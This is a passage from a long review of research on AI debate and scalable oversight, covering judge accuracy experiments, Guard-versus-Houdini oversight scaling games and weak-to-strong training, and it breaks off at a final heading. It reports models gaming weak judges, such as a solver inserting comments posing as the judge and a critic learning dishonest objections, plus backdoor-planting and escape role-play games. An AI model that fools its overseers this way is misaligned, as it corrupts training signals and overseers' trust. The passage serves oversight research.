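The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and keeps it until it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, that combination wins every round, so the Proposer never tries another. Over 1,000 rounds, the debaters then average at least 250 mistakes, although the Proposer averages at most 1.5 losses. If the Responder always argues for the opposite answer instead, every combination except the right one loses immediately, and the debaters average at most 1.5 mistakes.

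A Responder that tries to minimise how many debates it loses in the worst case might agree with the Proposer. In that case, the Proposer is always right and has an irrefutable argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies are equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues propose that it should minimise regret instead, which here means not counting losses in rounds where the Proposer was right and had an irrefutable argument. They prove that the number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

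Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use the worst-case standard. It rewards a Responder for the debates it actually wins, so one that sometimes objected would learn that objecting helps it win. But it may never object, and training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a Responder makes a precise, correct objection once in 10,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that it makes even one in 1,000 debates. Meanwhile, training reinforces any bluff that sometimes works.

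In another example, opposing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. For one question, the judge announces the correct answer whatever anyone argues. For the others, a Responder can make any Proposer lose half its debates, so a Proposer that keeps guessing on the first question still minimises its worst-case regret, even though the first verdict gave it the answer. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training models to cooperate may be promising. But a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would also minimise its worst-case regret, so opposing debaters don't have to fail this way. Cooperation also assumes that both models are trying to give correct answers, which is what oversight is meant to achieve.

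### What misjudged rounds do to learning

The results about unreliable judges apply even to debaters that cooperate. Suppose the same answer is correct for every question, and three of the four possible exchanges of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters that argue at random and go with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the debaters argue. The share of correct verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts contain no information and the debaters are wrong half the time.

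In general, if the dimension is d and the judge gets k rounds wrong, a randomised strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. For some sets of judges, no strategy can do better than a constant multiple of kd. When learners see a supposedly correct answer after each round and k of those answers are wrong, they make only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

To see where the multiplication comes from, suppose one of 40 arguments would prove the answer is yes if it is, and the debaters can try two arguments per round. With a perfect judge, they can try all 40 in 20 rounds. If the judge may wrongly dismiss the right argument up to 100 times, they have to try each argument 101 times before ruling it out, so ruling out all 40 takes 2,020 rounds. Until then, they don't know whether the answer is yes or no.

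These bounds assume that the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. Random errors would rarely do that much harm, but training can push debaters towards the arguments that the judge gets wrong.

### Habits that work on only one judge

A model can pick up bad habits from a judge that never changes during training, just as a Go program does when it trains against a single weak player. Irving, once an amateur of about 1-dan strength, told 80,000 Hours that this happens to people too, and that his own play gets worse if he faces too many weak opponents at a high handicap.

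Kenton and colleagues measured the effect in their mathematics experiment before adding a critic. A weaker judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share that accepted it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as its opponent. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

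The solver learned to fool the judge sooner when it had only a fifth of the training problems. Fooling the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has the same weak spots on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made things worse, and so did making the solver write in short numbered steps.

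A better judge may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before they answer scored well with a stronger reference judge, while models trained against simpler judges did not. But the first group achieved those scores by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored well on common benchmarks that use a strong AI judge.

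### Debaters with assigned sides

In early training experiments, researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which the debaters learn through self-play and the judge trains on questions with known answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned Llama models to debate reading comprehension questions with two possible answers, and compared debate with consultancy. Both debaters spoke at the same time, so each could see only what the opponent had said in earlier turns.

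After debate training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher (p < 10⁻⁶). According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The comparison was fairer to consultancy than an earlier one because the researchers trained a calibrated judge, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the earlier comparison, the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

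This experiment shows that training for persuasion can help a judge, but not whether training leads a model to choose the correct answer, because the researchers chose the answer for it.

### Training a solver and a critic together

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver chose its own answer, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't get.

| What the solver trains on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
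|---|---|
| The judge's verdict | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on correct answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of these problems itself. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

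The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one on correct answers. The statistical analysis also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles like the one between the agent and the critic limited to one check. They paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they found no clear cycling.

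The solver's training even overcame an instruction to be dishonest. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes adding remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since bad behaviour learned in training may be harder to remove than bad behaviour that comes from an instruction.

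The critic became less honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way when instructed to make the strongest case against the solver. The reward explains this, because confirming a solution helps the critic's opponent win. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some training algorithms have no good equilibrium, while others pull a model towards good behaviour if it starts close enough. More training with this reward is unlikely to make the critic honest. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that even debaters that play honestly within the rules can pursue other unwanted aims.

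The solver's improvement also depended on limiting the critic. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent experiment they describe, a Qwen model trained on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse.

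### Whether the critic has to learn too

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn, and the results were no better than with no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise in 2026 using a cheaper substitute for training. For each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question.

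They then imitated training by selecting from these samples. As in a Stackelberg game, they found the most damaging critiques of each solution, then favoured the solutions that best withstood them. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them less accurate, and adding an ordinary critique reversed this. But selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question.

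The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best of about ten samples for each question separately, so a solver can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Over a long training run, a solver can learn such tricks, and a critic that never changes becomes another fixed opponent whose weak spots it can exploit. Arcadia Alignment also says its sample was too small to detect minor benefits from a better critic, and that these might appear only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

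If a fixed critic were enough, debate training would take much less compute. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions.

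## Experiments with weaker judges: when debate helps

Most experiments on debate test whether it makes a judge more accurate than deciding alone or listening to one adviser would, and the results have varied between experiments. Because they use people or existing models and leave out the training, these experiments can't show whether a model would learn to be honest.

### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

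Sandwiching uses a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who check the result at the end.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was getting medical advice from GPT-3, a language model. It had absorbed more information about illness than the Reddit users she might otherwise ask, but nothing made it give the best advice it could. People without medical training would try to get that advice from it, and doctors would grade the results.

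Cotra sees this as practice for supervising systems that no expert can check. If the same tools let several kinds of non-experts match the experts in several fields, she sees no particular reason for the tools to stop working once a model became slightly better than the best experts, though that is only a small step past human ability. She also accepts that her projects aren't designed to catch a model that behaves well only until training ends.

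One commenter compared the non-experts to business owners who need a lawyer to write a contract they can't judge, and said that centuries of practice had produced no good solution. Another suggested that people who could do the task can easily be turned into non-experts by giving them too little time or withholding some facts. The reading experiments described below each use one of these methods.

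Anthropic ran the first test in 2022, using a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. One group of people answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection that several later debate experiments also use. Every question had four options. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then another 100 without it.

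| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each group started with five people. The design needs non-experts, meaning people who do worse alone than the model does, so Anthropic dropped one person from each group who had done better. The results for people therefore come from four participants per task.

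The participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but doubt its arithmetic. On the exam questions, they would ask about each option separately and wipe the assistant's memory in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. They still trusted it too much. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could count on.

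The assistant in this test had no reason to push a wrong answer. In a debate, one side has to defend a wrong answer as well as it can, and Anthropic pointed out that this makes debate a harder and more realistic test.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first debates about QuALITY stories didn't help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look through the story. They did best when they saw both sides' quotations without the arguments.

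The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because neither side answered the other, so they added a round of rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision, again with access to the story. They were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Accuracy fell slightly as judges saw more of the debate, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

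Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In the consultancies, one person defended an answer that was right half the time and had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys.

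When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per turn as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests. Each judge stated a probability for each answer and scored log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and only the human debates had a better average, at −0.89. The average was −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies.

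A few months later, debates between models did help in another experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the one that a second model rated most persuasive was used. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Language model judges chose correctly between two answers 48% of the time without help, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges were correct 60%, 78% and 88% of the time, respectively.

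Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but it fell as consultants became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness didn't require the correct answers, so a developer could do the same on questions nobody can answer. But Khan and colleagues call their results only weak evidence that debate between optimal players would reveal the truth. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

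### Who chooses the evidence

Debaters in the 2023 and 2024 experiments could prove that a quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to settings where this is possible. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot that supports the wrong answer, and a judge who hadn't read the story would have no way to tell.

Michael and colleagues found that human debates produced more correct verdicts than human consultancies, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate's advantage therefore probably doesn't come simply from showing the judge more of the story. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have quoted.

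This may also explain the 2022 failures. Even without arguments, Parrish and colleagues' judges saw quotations chosen by both sides and could look them up in the story. The baseline therefore already included an opponent's main contribution.

More turns have made little difference. Rebuttals didn't help in a 2022 experiment, and Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not human judges could ask questions between rounds. But stopping too soon can hurt accuracy. In a 2023 experiment, judges had decided after the opening statements, before either side could reply, in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong.

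### Consultants who have to defend the wrong answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Suppose the consultant is a model that knows the right answer to 80% of questions, and the judge believes whatever it says. The judge will be right 80% of the time if the model chooses which answer to defend, but only 50% of the time if the experimenter assigns it one of two answers at random. A debate that gives 76% accuracy would therefore be 26 points better than consultancy with assigned answers, but 4 points worse than consultancy where the model chooses.

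Michael and colleagues chose random assignment as a worst case and acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time. But the 80% in the example would do little to reassure a developer who suspects that the model chooses dishonestly on the questions that matter.

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer can also make consultancy look better than it should. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 was less convincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. In two tests in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a model acting as verifier likewise rejected most of the defences that another model wrote for answers it had been told were wrong. Consultancy would be a much weaker baseline with a model that lies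 well.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison beyond reading comprehension to mathematics, programming, logic and questions that combine text with images. Weak language models judged strong ones. The judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The advantage was smaller than in the hidden-story experiments, and it was weak or absent when the judge could see all the material. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate could even do worse in those cases than asking the judge for an answer directly.

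*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks for the reason. One model writes and defends a solution, and a critic, which is free to agree, gives its opinion. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the first model defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

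The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, because a judge who approves every solution can have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right.

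| Arguing model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
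| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The range in the first row comes from two different prompts for the judge. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap.

In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was after seeing the solution alone. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing to add.

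The judges also differed in how they used the critic. The three that benefited usually checked its claims themselves. Among the cases it judged correctly, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The small Qwen judge also checked less.

In the successful pairs, the critic mainly made the judge less likely to approve incorrect solutions. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a bad solution teaches the model to produce more like it. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help the judge as much, so the benefit there doesn't come just from hearing more or using more computing power.

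Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two pairs that failed both had programming tasks, and neither condition held in either pair, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered. But a developer could measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

### Judges who start with an opinion

In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, the judges started without a strong opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People who judge public questions, however, usually start with an opinion, and a debate might only strengthen it.

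*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate helps human judges from two groups with different beliefs assess claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, where judges hear from a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. An adviser who agreed with the judges tended to strengthen their belief whether or not it was true, and judges often resisted one who disagreed. Debate also made the judges' confidence match the facts more closely.

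The gain of about seven points is modest compared with the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where human judges scored 28 points higher after a debate than judges without help. Judges who know nothing about a story can gain more from any evidence than judges who already know something about the pandemic.

### Letting the two sides change their minds

Jiang and colleagues argue that debate asks too much of a weak judge, who has to choose between two arguments that may both be too hard to follow. Their alternative, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from human mediation. It has these steps:

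1. Two models answer a question independently and give their reasons. If they disagree, the discussion starts.
2. Each model reads the other's reasons and looks for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each decides how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. The discussion ends when they agree, or after five turns. The judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

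In debate, by comparison, each model has to defend its first answer to the end.

The researchers tested the protocol on 620 hard questions from two sets of graduate-level questions and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept only questions that exactly one model in the pair initially answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

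| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and in 11 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random.

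As the last row of the table shows, always accepting the better model's first answer would have beaten every protocol on average, although a developer might not know in advance which model is better. For GPT-4o and Claude, reading two separate cases was also more useful than letting the models talk. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its moves, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes the reverse. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right 64% of the time, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time after the discussion.

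The judge does very little in this protocol. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues counted, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. If the judge always accepts an agreement, its accuracy is

P(both models end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an open dispute. Suppose 60% of discussions end in agreement on the right answer, 36% in agreement on the wrong one, and 4% in disagreement. A judge who tosses a coin is right 62% of the time, and a perfect judge 64%. In a debate, the coin-tosser is right 50% of the time and the perfect judge 100%. A weak judge therefore does better with Disagreement Resolution, but a strong judge has almost no chance to correct the models. In the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points from Disagreement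 Resolution over debate, while stronger ones lost about three.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that their protocol beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' stated confidence is accurate. If β is the average squared error of that confidence, both models end up right at least 1 − 8β of the time. This guarantee is better than a coin toss only if β is below 1/16. In the experiments, β is roughly 0.25. The models could only report low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers counted as 25%, 50% and 75%, so even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have had a β of exactly 1/16. The evidence for the protocol therefore comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

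The most serious limitation is that Jiang and colleagues assume both models are trying to find the right answer. They say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. But debate gives the honest side a reason to keep objecting, whereas in Disagreement Resolution a persuasive liar can convince its opponent and leave the judge with a false consensus. The protocol also can't start when both models make the same mistake, because they don't disagree.

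### The experiments in order

The figures are not directly comparable across rows, because the questions and the number of possible answers differ.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges | What the judge could read | Baseline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, one round | People | 194 online workers | The story, for 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | No gain |
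| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two rounds | People | 16 selected freelancers | The story, for up to five minutes | Quotations without arguments: 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Quotations only | Consultancy: 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | Consultancy: 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | Quotations only | Alone: 48%; consultancy: 54% | 76% |
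| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 people | Quotations only | Alone: 60%; consultancy: 78% | 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Strong models | Weaker models | Varied by task | Consultancy; direct answer | Smaller gains over consultancy; mixed against a direct answer |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | AI systems | People | The claim and the arguments | Consultancy: 60.0% | 70.1% |
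| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026 | Strong models | Weaker models | Everything | Open consultancy | −0.2 to +15.7 points of macro-F1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Two strong models | Two weaker models | Everything | Alone: 19.6%; two consultants: 57.0% | 49.2% |

### Does hiding a story imitate a more capable system?

Debate has succeeded most clearly in experiments that hid the story from the judge. Jiang and colleagues object that lacking information is a poor stand-in for lacking ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can still notice when a debater contradicts themselves, and one genuine quotation may settle the question. But with a physics argument, a judge may be unable to find the wrong line even after reading all of them, and no quotation will help.

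Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, as do Khan and colleagues. But some of the advantage AI systems have over people does come from having read more. Michael and colleagues note that a story, like the evidence on many scientific questions, is far too long to fit into a debate. The AI agent that fits 100 statistical models and reports one is in the same position as a debater with a hidden story. A critic can quote the one log entry that matters, so the judge doesn't need to read the others.

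Hiding the text also isolates the effect of the arguments, since the judge can't find the answer alone. But almost any source of evidence looks useful compared with guessing, so comparing debate with consultancy is more informative than comparing it with no help.

Debate has also helped judges who could see everything, as three of the five pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* show. In those debates, the critic could still point to something specific, such as an input that makes the program fail or a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule. Like a verified quotation, this is something the judge can check without being able to solve the problem. A small model may be unable to check much of the argument over a graduate-level science question, which would fit the chance-level results that Jiang and colleagues report for debate. Nobody has varied whether the judge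 can check the critic's points while keeping the task and models the same, so this explanation for the differing results remains a guess.

Another weakness of all these experiments is that nobody trained the dishonest side to win. Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Khan and colleagues used models whose training had made them inclined to be honest, and don't know whether debate would work with deceptive ones. A three-round exchange about a short story, with quotations to settle disputes, also leaves very little room for an obfuscated argument.

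## How far the overseer may lag behind the system

Most experiments with weaker judges test a few fixed pairs of models, which makes it hard to tell what happens as the capability gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this with games between an overseer, the "Guard", and a system that tries to get past it, the "Houdini". More than a dozen language models played both roles against one another, and the paper compares each model's record in each role with its general ability.

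### Turning win rates into ratings

Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one as a Guard (E_G) and one as a Houdini (E_H). The formula comes from chess:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and it wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%. It wins 24% of games when it is 200 points behind and 1% when it is 800 behind.

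Engels and colleagues would like oversight to meet numerical standards similar to those for other dangerous technologies. In the US, for example, a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage must be below 1 in 10,000 per year. To lose only one game in 10,000, a Guard would need a lead of about 1,600 points.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected a model's rating in a particular game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some threshold the model can't play at all, so its game rating is flat. Above the threshold, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to the game rating. The rating is flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can. In noughts and crosses, for example, one superintelligent player would have no advantage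 over another.

All three stages appeared in a counting game in which players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. In the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide whether to fit the results with a straight line or a line with flat ends.

### Why the same gap matters more in some games

| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
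|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The Elo formula applies to ability in the game, so the Guard's chance of winning depends on how many game points the Houdini gains from its 400-point lead in general ability. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. If the Houdini line has a slope of 1, 400 extra general points become 400 game points and the Guard wins 1 game in 11, or 9%. With a slope of 0.5 the Guard wins 24% of the time, with a slope of 2 it wins 1%, and with a slope of zero the gap makes no difference.

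The slope of the Guard line matters too, because it determines who is ahead at equal ability. If Guards improve faster than Houdinis, a capable Guard does better than a weak one when each faces a Houdini 400 points above it.

In Debate, the Houdini line is almost flat because a more capable model argues both the right and the wrong side better. The 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. On one of the four question sets, more capable judges were hardly better than weak ones.

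Houdinis barely improve with general ability in Wargames either, yet the Guard's estimated success rate is only 9.4%. Such a small improvement can't explain much of the Guard's low success rate, so the Houdinis probably have a large advantage to begin with.

In Backdoor Code, the Guards start with the advantage but the Houdini line is steeper. More capable Houdinis more often produced a backdoor that worked, meaning that the program still passed its normal tests but failed on an input the Houdini had chosen. The Guards were about as likely to catch a working backdoor from a more capable Houdini as from a less capable one, so the line might flatten when models can write a working backdoor every time.

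Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the Guard starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does.

### Overseeing in several small steps

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on until the chain reaches the target system. The gap between overseer and system is smaller at each step than if the first model oversaw the target directly, but every step has to succeed.

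Suppose both lines have a slope of 1. Let D be the total gap in general ability, A the Guard's advantage in game points when both sides have equal general ability, and n the number of equal steps. The Guard is then D/n − A points behind at each step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

With D = 400 and no advantage for Guards, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting it into two steps of 200 points raises the chance of success at each step to 24%, but both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If Guards have an advantage of 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time.

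| Total gap | Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1 |
| 400 | 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 2 |
| 400 | 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 3.1% | 13.0% | 5 (25.3%) |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, or if Houdinis are far ahead. Numerically, they found that a single step was best whenever Houdinis had any advantage. If Guards have a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step per 174 points of D.

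When the slopes differ, the Guards' advantage over the Houdinis changes along the chain. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards improve faster than Houdinis as both become more capable, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the Houdinis overtake the Guards and one step is best again.

The success rates in the earlier table already assume the best number of steps, and they fall further as the gap grows. According to the accompanying blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the rates approach zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, except for debate, which levels off near 50%.

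The model also assumes that a Houdini becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. But catching an AI's backdoor doesn't make the AI honest. Somebody would have to retrain it and then confirm that the retraining had worked, and none of the four games includes these steps.

Multiplying the success rates also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and say that dependence between steps could make errors compound or cancel out. Since different models tend to make the same mistakes, a flaw that gets past one overseer may well get past the next.

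Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly as they build new systems. If each attempt carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven attempts.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Developers could instead train the strong model (the student) on the labels of a weaker one (the teacher), mistakes included. Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

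(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The 2023 results varied greatly by task. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the gap was small. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the most worrying result because RLHF depends on such predictions.

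Burns and colleagues also tried a chain like the one in nested oversight, with two models of intermediate size between teacher and student. The chain clearly helped in chess, where students had done worse as the gap widened. It helped only slightly on the language tasks, where a wider gap had not hurt, and it did not help in predicting preferences.

Training for too long was another problem. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the peak.

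### When a student can surpass its teacher

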